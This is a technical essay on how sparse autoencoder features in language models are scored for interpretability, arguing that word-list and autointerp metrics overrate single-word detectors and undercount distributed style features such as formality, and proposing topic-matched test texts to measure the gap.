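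To validate the tests, Liu and Deng showed a language model each feature's top five tokens and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the tests closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which leaves out the difficult cases in between. The model was also instructed in the prompt that "generic high-frequency vocabulary" is not coherent, with a list containing "the", "and" and "a" as an example to reject. Some of the agreement on lists of mixed function words therefore comes from the instructions. Variants of "your" could still pass, because the instructions allowed a word together with its inflections and translations.

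Even so, the judge found a coherent meaning in about 14% of the Gemma-2-9B output lists that had failed every test. Some of these lists probably come from topical features, since a close family of words, such as planets or kitchen appliances, counts as coherent under the prompt however the words are spelled.

Liu and Deng also checked whether the accepted features affect the model's output. They took a passage that strongly activates a semantic feature, set that feature to zero, and measured the change in the score (logit) of the feature's own top token. For comparison, they zeroed a feature that had failed all three tests, was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Across 16 sets of tests, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88%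 to 100% of pairs.

This is good evidence that the accepted features promote the words on their lists, but weaker evidence that the rejected features do little. The measured token was always the one the semantic feature promoted most, so there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect it. A measure that covers the whole vocabulary also showed much larger effects for the semantic features, but it used a passage where the semantic feature was most active. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, and the paired features had similar vectors but not necessarily similar activations. It would be fairer to test each feature on the passage where it is most active.

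Liu and Deng object to the assumption that every feature has a semantic explanation, but they do not treat the rejected features as useless. They study how features direct *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. In each attention head, a position has a query, which determines where it attends, and a key, which determines how much attention it receives. They call a feature a *query specialist* if, in a simulation using the weights, it gives more than 95% of its attention in some head to ten other features. About 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B qualify. Removing query specialists typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing comparable features.

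In most Gemma layers, features that fail the word-list tests are more involved in attention than those that pass. In Llama's early layers, the features that recognise input tokens are more involved than the others. Neither result shows how many of the rejected features track form, because the group could include formality features, topical features with varied vocabularies and features with no clear meaning. But a feature can clearly fail the word-list tests and still have a function in the model.

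### Function words and embedding cosine

The evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that function words do not score badly on cosine similarity, even though "the", "of" and "but" have little meaning in common.

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared the distances between word embeddings in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B with several properties of the words. During training, words of the same part of speech moved closer together, and so did words with similar frequency ranks. Function words are nearly all very common, so either tendency could bring them together, and Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that this makes the two effects hard to separate.

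*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that Qwen, Llama and Mistral models encode the most common tokens mainly in particular parts of the output vocabulary matrix. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) found that each word class has its own directions in older-style word vectors. The overlap between two halves of a class exceeded its overlap with any other class by 0.12 for nouns and by 0.14 for "other words", a category that presumably includes the function words. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) had already noted that the vectors of words with similar frequency lie closer together than the words' meanings justify.

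The main evidence on the other side comes from Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022). *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* compares the vectors that the language model BERT computes for the same word in different sentences. For the most common words, people judged that 54% of sentence pairs used the word in the same sense, while a cosine cutoff gave only 25%. Cosine therefore understates the similarity of frequent words in this setting. But BERT's vectors for a word change with the sentence, whereas Liu and Deng compare fixed vectors, and the test words were nouns and verbs.

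Cosine similarity may also give low scores to some topical lists. Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia's embedding distances correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similarity ("car" and "truck") but at only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness ("car" and "road"). A feature for road travel that promotes "car", "road", "driver" and "petrol" could score lower than one that promotes names of vehicles. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that embeddings form clusters, often with more than ten members, of capitalised and inflected variants around one main token, so the cosine test partly gives high scores to the same spelling variants as the edit-distance test.

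An evaluator can find out whether the cosine test causes an undercount for a given model by computing the average cosine for ten connectives, ten pronouns and several topical lists of ten words, using the model's own vocabulary matrix. Without this check, there is no good reason to attribute an undercount to the test.

### A census of "high-level" features

*Beyond Token Scale* uses a definition of meaning instead of a word list. It divides text into *chunks* of 32 to 512 tokens and trains SAEs on the average activation of a chunk, in place of the activation of each token. The model is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and each dictionary has 65,536 features. Leaving out a term that revives inactive features, the two main training objectives for neighboring chunks A and B from the same document are

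$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A \rVert^2\right]$$

where **μ** is a chunk's average activation and **ŷ** is the SAE's output. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the chunk it receives. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the neighboring chunk, which the model has processed separately. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both.

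A simple model shows why predicting the neighbor favors a shared topic. Suppose each chunk's average activation is the sum of a topic component **t**, a register component **r** and a component **e** for the details of its wording:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_A = \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{e}_A \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_B = \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{e}_B$$

If the wording details of the two chunks are unrelated and average to zero, knowing **e**_A does not help predict chunk B, and the best prediction under squared error is an estimate of **t** + **r**. Only about 128 features can be active at once, so any used for **e**_A would be wasted. The Mean-Chunk SAE, however, must also reconstruct **e**_A.

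The paper draws the conclusion for topic, but the same reasoning applies to register. A formal document is usually formal in both chunks, and a writer who uses "I" and "but" unusually often in one chunk will probably do so in the next. Training on neighboring chunks should therefore discourage single-word detectors and features for local syntax while still allowing distributed style features. How many style features the training produces would depend on how much of the difference between documents' activations comes from register compared with topic.

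For its census, the paper drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and gave a language model ten passages, from ten different documents, that strongly activated each one. The judge placed every feature at one of three levels:

- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages.
- Level 1 means that a surface rule alone explains at least eight.
- Level 2 means that a coherent "semantic or functional concept" is the best explanation for at least six.

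A feature counted as high-level only if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was enough to explain it. By this standard, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK, a standard SAE that works token by token. Both samples are large enough that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain cannot come from predicting neighbors, because the Mean-Chunk objective does not involve neighbors.

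The rubric's surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, punctuation, local syntax and named entities. A perfect detector for "your" fails, as does a perfect detector for questions that end in "isn't it?". Some topical features can fail too. If all ten passages for a Golden Gate Bridge feature contained the bridge's name, the judge could reasonably reject it. "Generic topical consistency" is not an acceptable explanation either, so a shared subject is not automatically enough. A feature is more likely to pass if its concept can appear in many different wordings.

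Formality is a borderline case because it is not on the list of surface rules, and a judge might or might not consider it a "functional concept". The paper's separate prompt for labelling features is broader and accepts "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function". A formality feature could therefore get an accurate label that scores well and still be missing from the 34.8%. The labelling prompt also tells the model not to look for a trigger token, which rules out the natural label for a "your" feature.

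Levels 0 and 1 both count as failures, so a low fraction could mean that the dictionary is full of noise or that it is full of clear features for punctuation and syntax. An evaluator should ask for the share of features at each level. Even then, the count of single-word detectors would be incomplete, because the judge saw no activation values. When a feature fires on one token in a passage of more than a hundred, a judge who cannot see which token may well miss the pattern and choose level 0.

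### Function words as "diluted focus"

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) proposes an SAE that uses more features for complex text and fewer for simple text. A small linear model predicts the text's complexity from the activations, and this prediction sets the number of active features between 20 and 320. The paper calls a feature interpretable if it activates on inputs with "clear conceptual relationships" and promotes words with consistent meanings.

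To illustrate the benefit, Yao and colleagues compare AdaptiveK with a standard SAE on one biomedical passage about muscle chemistry after exercise. AdaptiveK activates on terms like "acetylcarnitine" and "resonance spectroscopy". The standard SAE also activates on "been", "groups", "generated" and "aimed", which they describe as semantically weak function words. They say this dilutes the features' focus and uses resources inefficiently.

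Of "been", "groups" and "aimed", only "been" is a function word. In the passage, "groups" is part of the chemical term "acetyl groups". "Aimed" comes from "this study aimed at", a phrase typical of research abstracts, so a feature that fires on it might be tracking that genre. A feature that is active on "been" could still represent a topic, since in the Mount Fuji experiment on Gemma2-9B, the model's answer depended on topical information at a line break. One passage also cannot establish a general difference between the two SAEs.

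A feature that promotes "your", "Your", "yours" and their translations should, however, meet the definition's requirement about promoted words. The examples include a similar feature for "title", "Title", "TITLE", "getTitle" and German "Titel", and others for variants of "abstract", "micro" and "expansion". Yet activity on words like "your" counts as a fault in the discussion of the biomedical passage.

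The linear model that predicts complexity shows that form can matter. Yao and colleagues trained it on ratings of several qualities, including lexical and syntactic complexity. Even in the small model Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72. So one direction in the activations tracks a property that is partly stylistic and applies to texts on any subject. If an SAE learned that direction as a feature, the feature would probably fail the requirement that the inputs activating it be conceptually related.

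### When meaning is a fair target

It is reasonable to look for meaning that survives rewording, as *Beyond Token Scale* illustrates with *backtracking*, where a reasoner abandons one plan and tries another. Someone who finds a route blocked and turns round is backtracking, with or without the word "wait", while a request to wait by the entrance involves no backtracking. A feature that only detects "wait" would be a poor tool for finding backtracking. The paper tests this separately by rewriting passages with and without their cue words.

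SAE features can also be used for document search. One test used them to find a chunk from the same document as a given chunk, among 749 candidates, when the two had very few words in common. The right chunk was in the top five 77.0% of the time with the Cross-Chunk SAE, and 64.1% with the best token-level SAE. This supports training on longer spans, but not necessarily excluding style, because two chunks of one document usually have the same author and register, which could also help to match them.

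Evaluating features only on meaning is fair when researchers state that choice and limit their conclusions to meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) test whether features distinguish the senses of a word. They find that SAEs with a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity are not necessarily better at this. Punctuation features are irrelevant to that question, so leaving them out does no harm. Liu and Deng are also mostly careful, since they call the features they accept "token-coherent" and investigate what the others do.

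The choice of definition leads to a false claim when researchers treat a failure to meet it as evidence about the model. Yao and colleagues come close to this when they call activity on function words inefficient. To support that, they would need to remove the activity and show that the model's predictions hardly change. An SAE that ignores "been" is more efficient only if the model's activations on that word contain nothing the model uses.

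The wording of a result often shows which kind of claim it is. For example, it is accurate to say that 25.6% of features in Gemma-2-9B have output lists that pass three tests of similarity and concentration, but not that only 25.6% of features are interpretable. The figure excludes a formality feature by definition and would roughly double if the cutoffs moved from the median to the 25th percentile.

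## Checking scores based on predicting when a feature fires

An evaluator can also score a feature by how well a judge predicts when it fires. In principle this treats topic and form alike, because a feature for formal prose could be as predictable as one for refrigeration, but the score depends on what the judge sees. The judge usually sees a one-sentence label, a few passages of about two dozen words with some tokens highlighted, or both.

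### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three of these scores test a written explanation of the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, run ten million tokens of text through a model and record where each feature fires. A language model then reads 40 passages that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short explanation. Another model, the judge, receives the explanation and some new passages, and does one of three tasks:

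- In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
- In *detection*, the judge decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage.
- In *fuzzing*, each passage arrives with some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the feature really fires on those tokens.

Detection and fuzzing scores are usually an accuracy or an AUC, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

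The same feature with the same correct label can get very different scores on these tasks. Suppose a formality feature fires with strength 1 on half the tokens in formal passages and is silent everywhere else. The judge has the label "formal prose", always recognises it, and sees equal numbers of formal and informal passages. In detection, the judge is right every time. In simulation, the judge cannot tell which half of a formal passage will activate the feature, so a natural guess is 1 for every token there and 0 elsewhere. The guess is then 1 for half of all tokens, the feature fires on a quarter of them, and the correlation is

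$$r = \frac{0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}\,\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.58$$

In fuzzing, if the wrongly marked tokens also come from formal passages, the judge can only guess, so the score is 0.5. A feature that fires on every "the" and is labelled 'the word "the"' would score 1 on all three tasks.

Fuzzing can also be too lenient. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation with the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Suppose a feature that fires on "the" only before superlatives ("the tallest") is labeled 'the word "the"'. In fuzzing, most of the wrongly marked tokens will be other words, so the judge does well. The label is nearly useless for detection, though. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, about 81% of random 32-token passages contain it, and the judge will predict that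 the feature fires in most of the passages where it doesn't. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score is a reason to check whether the label leaves out the context.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages. Fuzzing scores correlated with these ratings at 0.69, simulation scores at 0.60 and detection scores at 0.59. The rating scale may have raised fuzzing's correlation, since people could give the top mark only if the explanation described "the activation of the tokens", which an accurate label like "formal prose" does not do.

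Detection works less well for features that fire often, because the judge needs some passages in which the feature doesn't fire. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens, scattered at random, only about 3% of 32-token passages contain no activation. A formality feature is easier to test because it doesn't fire in most informal passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* raises the problem with frequent features and adds that yes-or-no judgments ignore how strongly a feature fires. It proposes asking the judge to rank three passages with weak, medium and strong activation. To test this, the researchers wrote wrong explanations for 80 synthetic features by swapping medium and strong activation. The ranking task favored the correct explanation for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. Ranking should suit style features such as formality, which comes in degrees.

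Even with ranking, the most active features (those that account for the largest share of activation) score lower than the rest, with 61.8% of orderings correct compared with 64.1% (chance is 16.7%). At least part of this gap probably reflects a real difference between the features, because the most active features were also less closely tied to a single concept in synthetic SAEs with known concepts, where no language model did the judging.

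All three tasks can also give a low score to a feature whose role is clearer in the model's output than in its input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6. The formality feature labeled "second-person recommendations" could have the same problem. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues propose *intervention scoring*, which measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of steering. On average, features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on it than features with high ones.

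### The intruder test

Paulo and Belrose score a feature without using an explanation. Their judge sees five numbered passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and their activating tokens are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. It has about as many highlighted tokens as the others, but they are chosen at random. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and the feature's score is the share of correct picks.

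In the July 2025 preprint, people found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features of the small model SmolLM2 135M, compared with 20% for guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85. The version published at ICLR 2026 covers 105 features, with nearly the same results (64% and 0.83). Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves.

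This is good evidence that a language model can replace a person on this task, but not that the task suits every feature. The person and the model read the same 32 tokens, so if a style is visible only over a page, both will miss it and still agree.

The test is almost trivial for a "your" feature, because four passages have "your" highlighted and the fifth has some other word highlighted. For the formality feature above, about half the tokens would be highlighted in each of the five passages, so the highlighting would help the judge little. The judge would have to notice that four passages on unrelated subjects are formal and one is not. That is feasible when the four are contracts and court rulings and the intruder is a text message. It is much harder when the intruder is a newspaper report, and the judge could easily pick the wrong passage because its subject is unusual.

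### Embedding scores

Even the intruder test needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper method. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector. For a new passage **q**, they compare its average cosine similarity to *N* passages that activate the feature (**e**⁺) and to *N* that do not (**e**⁻):

$$\Delta(\mathbf{q}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}^{+}_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}^{-}_i)\right)$$

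If the activating passages form a cluster, Δ is positive when **q** activates the feature and negative when it does not. The score is the AUC for telling the two cases apart.

In the preprint, the embedding score correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the score's low sensitivity to the activating token, since an ordinary embedding model is unlikely to capture what the highlighting marks mean. The unmodified embedding score is therefore unusual in that it probably underrates single-word detectors. It might detect a strong register, since embeddings carry some information about style, but differences in subject would often obscure it.

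For the published version, Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a larger embedding model on passages with highlighting. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78, about the same as fuzzing (0.77) and well above detection (0.48). But they took the training passages from about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. If distributed style features rarely pass that filter, the embedding model had few of them to learn from. The high correlation also reflects agreement with a test in which highlighting reveals the answer for single-word detectors.

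### What a 32-token passage hides

A style is often a difference in how frequently a writer uses common words, and a short passage is a poor sample of a frequency. Suppose one style uses "I" 15 times per 1,000 words and another uses it 5 times. If each word is an independent draw, the share of 32-word passages with no "I" at all is

$$(1 - 0.015)^{32} \approx 62\% \qquad (1 - 0.005)^{32} \approx 85\%$$

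The first style uses "I" three times as often as the second, but most passages in either style do not contain it. A judge who assigns passages with an "I" to the first style and the rest to the second is right 62% of the time. With 1,000-word passages and a cutoff at ten uses, the judge is right about 95% of the time. The real windows are 32 tokens long, which is usually fewer than 32 words.

The intruder test gives the judge four activating passages, but this helps less than one might expect. If all four came from the first style and the intruder from the second, there would be only about a 2% chance that "I" appeared in all four and not in the intruder. The judge would also have to guess that "I" was the relevant word.

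Highlighted tokens partly offset this. If the feature fires on "I" itself, every activating passage contains a highlighted "I", however rare the word is. This reveals a detector for "I", but it doesn't show whether the model also tracks how often the writer uses the word. A feature for first-person style could fire on the verbs, commas and line breaks between one "I" and the next, which would make the highlighting look random.

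Paulo and colleagues say their pipeline probably misses features that are active over longer contexts, and they leave these for future work. Using longer passages would mean showing the explaining model fewer examples or paying for a stronger model. They also report that small changes in passage length made little difference to scores. But that result is an average over more than 500 features, and most features can be explained from 32 tokens, so it is weak evidence about the few that can't. An evaluator could rerun detection on passages of several hundred words for only the candidate style features, which would take far less compute than rerunning it for the whole dictionary.

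### High scores from random networks

More direct evidence shows that these scores can be too high for simple features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The random copies had not learned to process language, but at the largest size, their features' fuzzing scores overlapped with those of the trained model. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

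When Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each token's starting vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred, fuzzing scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the copies with random weights score above chance because a token has the same starting vector every time it occurs, so an SAE can still learn a feature for "the" or "security" that a judge can easily recognise.

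To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy, as Liu and Deng did for their word lists, to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random copies, entropy tended to stay low, and the features with higher entropy got lower scores. But some features of the trained models had both high entropy and high scores. A feature can do well on fuzzing without a trigger word, so these results do not support the claim that autointerp scores reject every feature that lacks one.

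A perfect score for a "the" detector accurately measures how predictable the feature is, but it is too high if read as evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. The same is true of a feature that fires only on "security", so the problem affects single-token features in general, not just function words. These detectors may be real, since a trained model does need to recognise "the". But an average score can be high just because the dictionary is full of them, so an evaluator should ask for separate averages for low-entropy and high-entropy features.

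Counting detectors individually can also inflate the total. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either vector to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. A judge would probably still find two clear features, because the two rarely fire together.

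### Temporal SAEs and lasting styles

Bhalla and colleagues built *temporal SAEs* because they thought ordinary ones found too many single-word detectors and other local features. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for slow features, which should stay steady from token to token, and leave 80% for fast ones. During training, the slow features have to reconstruct the model's activations as well as they can alone, and the fast features make up the difference. A further term keeps the slow features steady. For a batch of *N* passages, its main part is

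$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\left(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

where **z** lists the slow features' activations at one token of a passage and *s* is cosine similarity. The loss is low when neighboring tokens in one passage have similar slow features and tokens from different passages do not.

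This formula has no term for meaning, so a lasting style can qualify as slow. A lasting style made of local words is harder to handle. Suppose the slow group contains a feature for personal narrative, active throughout a memoir, and a detector for "I". Their activations are (1, 0) just before an "I" and (1, 1) at the "I". The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.71, but it would be 1 without the detector, so training tends to push the detector into the fast group.

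If a writer uses "I" 15 times per 1,000 words, the individual uses would then activate a fast feature about once every 67 words. The habit itself would appear among the slow features only if the model also represents it on the words in between. Bhalla and colleagues list "linguistic style" among the influences on a speaker's choice of words, but do not assign it to either group. Broad register seems steady enough to appear among the slow features. When they spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, one of the eight most active features had the label "Formal language". Someone who reads only the slow features, treating them as the semantic ones, might therefore find formality but miss the pronouns and connectives.

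The distance between the compared tokens affects what the slow group learns. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbor, a small classifier using the SAE's features became better at identifying which question a token came from (by 0.11) and worse at identifying its part of speech (by 0.10). A longer distance, like training on whole chunks, seems to favor properties that persist across tokens, including style.

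Temporal SAEs did what their designers wanted on tests of subject matter, where they clearly outperformed ordinary SAEs. The autointerp scores did not register the improvement:

| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka (similar split, no steadiness term) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK (standard) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The scores come from a form of detection in *SAEBench*, a standard set of SAE tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that automated interpretability often struggles to differentiate between architectures. The table is consistent with single-token features being easy to score well on and slow features getting no credit for being more abstract. But the slow features could also be vaguer and deserve slightly lower scores. An average over the whole dictionary cannot distinguish between these explanations, and separate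 scores for the slow and fast groups would be more informative.

### How repeatable the scores are

To interpret a score difference of 0.02, an evaluator needs to know how much the score changes when the SAE stays the same. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rescored the same features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (ICML 2026), changing one step of the procedure at a time. They report the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then for the larger Apertus-8B.

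| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Drawing a new random set of passages from the same text mostly reshuffled the ranking of features, even for detection, the most stable score overall. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Together, scoring choices such as the draw accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

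Scores can legitimately vary somewhat with the text collection, particularly for style features. A feature for legal prose should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text.

A single detection score is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a particular formality feature. Averaging over several draws helps. If the errors are independent and one draw has reliability *R*, the average of *k* draws has reliability

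$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws for detection on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. For simulation, the estimated reliability is zero or below, so the formula gives no number of draws that would be enough.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.77 that Paulo and Belrose found between fuzzing and human judgment. A score with a reliability of 0.35 can't be expected to have a correlation higher than √0.35, or about 0.59, with any other measure. Their fuzzing scores must have been more reliable, perhaps because they used 100 prompts per feature or because their features differed more from one another. Reliability depends on the procedure and the sample of features, so an evaluator should measure it again for each new set-up.

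Averages over many features vary much less. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the *SAEBench* autointerp test on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B with five different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is likely to be real. By that standard, the 0.04 gap between the temporal and BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia is probably more than noise, although Chanin's threshold comes from a different model.

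Chanin also trained four close variants of one SAE design, three times each, and autointerp scores did not reliably distinguish the variants. Chanin used artificial features with known answers to check whether some other metrics were correct, but could not check autointerp scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning in natural language for a judge to describe.

Averaging scores over hundreds of features cancels random errors but not a shared bias. If every distributed style feature scores too low for the same reason, their average will also be too low, even if it is steady. Random errors still affect the measured undercount, because they push some good features below the cutoff and some bad ones above it. This usually brings the acceptance rates of two groups closer together, so random errors are more likely to make the measured undercount too small than too large.

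### Which features of form each score favors

None of these studies scored a labelled set of style features, so the right-hand column below is based on how each test works. Results from random networks provide stronger evidence for single-word detectors, at least for fuzzing. "Overrates" means the score is higher than the feature deserves as evidence of something the model has learned.

| Score | Single-word detector | Distributed style feature |
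|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Overrates, because one word predicts the activation | Underrates, because the judge cannot tell which tokens will activate it |
| Detection | Overrates if the feature fires on every use of the word; may underrate if it fires on some uses and the label omits the context | Least biased of the three label-based scores if the label is right and the style is obvious in 32 tokens; misses differences of rate |
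| Fuzzing | Overrates, even with an incomplete label | Underrates, often severely |
| Intruder test | Overrates, because the highlighted word gives the answer | Underrates subtle styles and differences of rate; may be fair for strong contrasts of register |
| Embedding, unmodified | Underrates, because it barely registers the highlighted word | Probably underrates when the passages differ in subject |
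| Embedding, fine-tuned | Probably overrates, like fuzzing | Probably underrates, since its training features had to pass fuzzing and detection |

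## Measuring the undercount with texts matched for topic

To measure the undercount, an evaluator needs a list of real features that does not depend on the metric under test. Otherwise, the bias that makes a metric reject formality features could also keep them off the list, hiding the undercount. One solution is to write texts that differ in form or in topic but not both, and record which features respond. The procedure below is a proposal, because none of the studies described here has measured the undercount directly, though several have tried parts of it.

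### Writing the texts

The evaluator chooses some topics and some forms and writes a passage for every combination. A grid of two topics and two forms could begin like this:

| Topic | Legal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boiler | "The landlord must repair the boiler within 14 days of written notice." | "Tell your landlord the boiler's broken and they've got two weeks to fix it." |
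| Cancelled train | "The operator must refund the fare within 14 days of written notice." | "Tell the train company they cancelled on you and they've got two weeks to pay up." |

Passages in the same row share a topic but differ in form, while those in the same column share a form but differ in topic. Both comparisons use every passage, so both searches have the same amount of text. Real passages should be several hundred words long, because differences in the rate of common words barely show in a single sentence. The forms should also vary in more than register, for example in person (first or third), sentence structure (simple or nested), and whether the text is assertion or fiction.

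In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a similar collection of 960 news paragraphs that vary in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. They could group the paragraphs by any one of these properties by keeping only the SAE features whose labels related to it, whereas ordinary text embeddings mostly grouped them by topic. So SAE features can carry information about style even when the subject varies, although choosing features by label would miss any style feature that had been labeled as a topic.

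A grid cannot separate a formality feature from a detector for "shall" if every legal passage contains "shall". *Beyond Token Scale* deals with the same problem for reasoning patterns such as backtracking. For each of five patterns, the researchers generated 500 passages and used 400 to choose one feature from each SAE. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents would trigger it. After fixing the features and thresholds, they had a language model rewrite the other 100 passages in two ways. The *cue-free* version keeps the reasoning pattern and the broad topic but removes telltale words like "wait". The *cue-only* version keeps such words and the setting but removes the pattern.

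The backtracking feature from the Mean-Chunk SAE detected 66% of the cue-free passages. The features from the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate allowed on ordinary text. This comparison favors Mean-Chunk, because the researchers rewrote the passages to remove words on which the token-level features had fired. On the original passages, the token-level Temporal SAE had the highest recall across the five patterns. The researchers also pooled the token-level features over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds. This lowered detection of the original backtracking passages by BatchTopK, the other token-level SAE, by 31 percentage points and raised its rejection of cue-only passages by 24.

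The same controls would work for formality. The evaluator would write formal passages without "shall", "hereby" or "thereof", and casual passages that quote those words. A distributed style feature should still fire on the formal passages, while a single-word detector should fire only where its word appears. As in *Beyond Token Scale*, the evaluator should fix the features and thresholds before writing the controls, and score every feature over the same length of text.

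### Finding the features that respond

Let *a*ᵢ(*t*, *s*) be the average activation per token of feature *i* in a passage about topic *t* written in form *s*. The feature's response to a change from form *s*′ to form *s*, averaged over *n* topics, is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \left[ a_i(t, s) - a_i(t, s') \right]$$

The evaluator calculates a feature's response to a change of topic in the same way as its response to a change of form, but with topic and form swapped. Features of form respond clearly to form and little to topic, and topical features do the reverse. Some features, such as one for tenancy agreements, will respond to both and belong in a separate group. The evaluator picks candidates using half of the passages and keeps those that respond in the same direction on the other half. The second half should cover new topics for features of form and new forms for topical features.

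Jiang and colleagues ran a search of this kind by having GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, then looking for features that fired in many more of the rewritten responses than the originals. The team's earlier post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, lists the labels of the top three features for five tones. Those for "casual" include "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". One label for "imaginative" describes a literary style "marked by heavy use of articles and possessives", so this kind of search can pick up function words. Other labels seem irrelevant to the tone, such as "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms" for "organized" and "Young adult recreational and social activities" for "funny".

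A feature can be relevant even when its label seems irrelevant. The other two top features for "organized" concern questions and answers, so the "Qt" feature may have fired on the "Q" that introduces a question. In that case it would be a single-word detector with a misleading topical label, and an evaluator who discarded it because of the label would add to the undercount.

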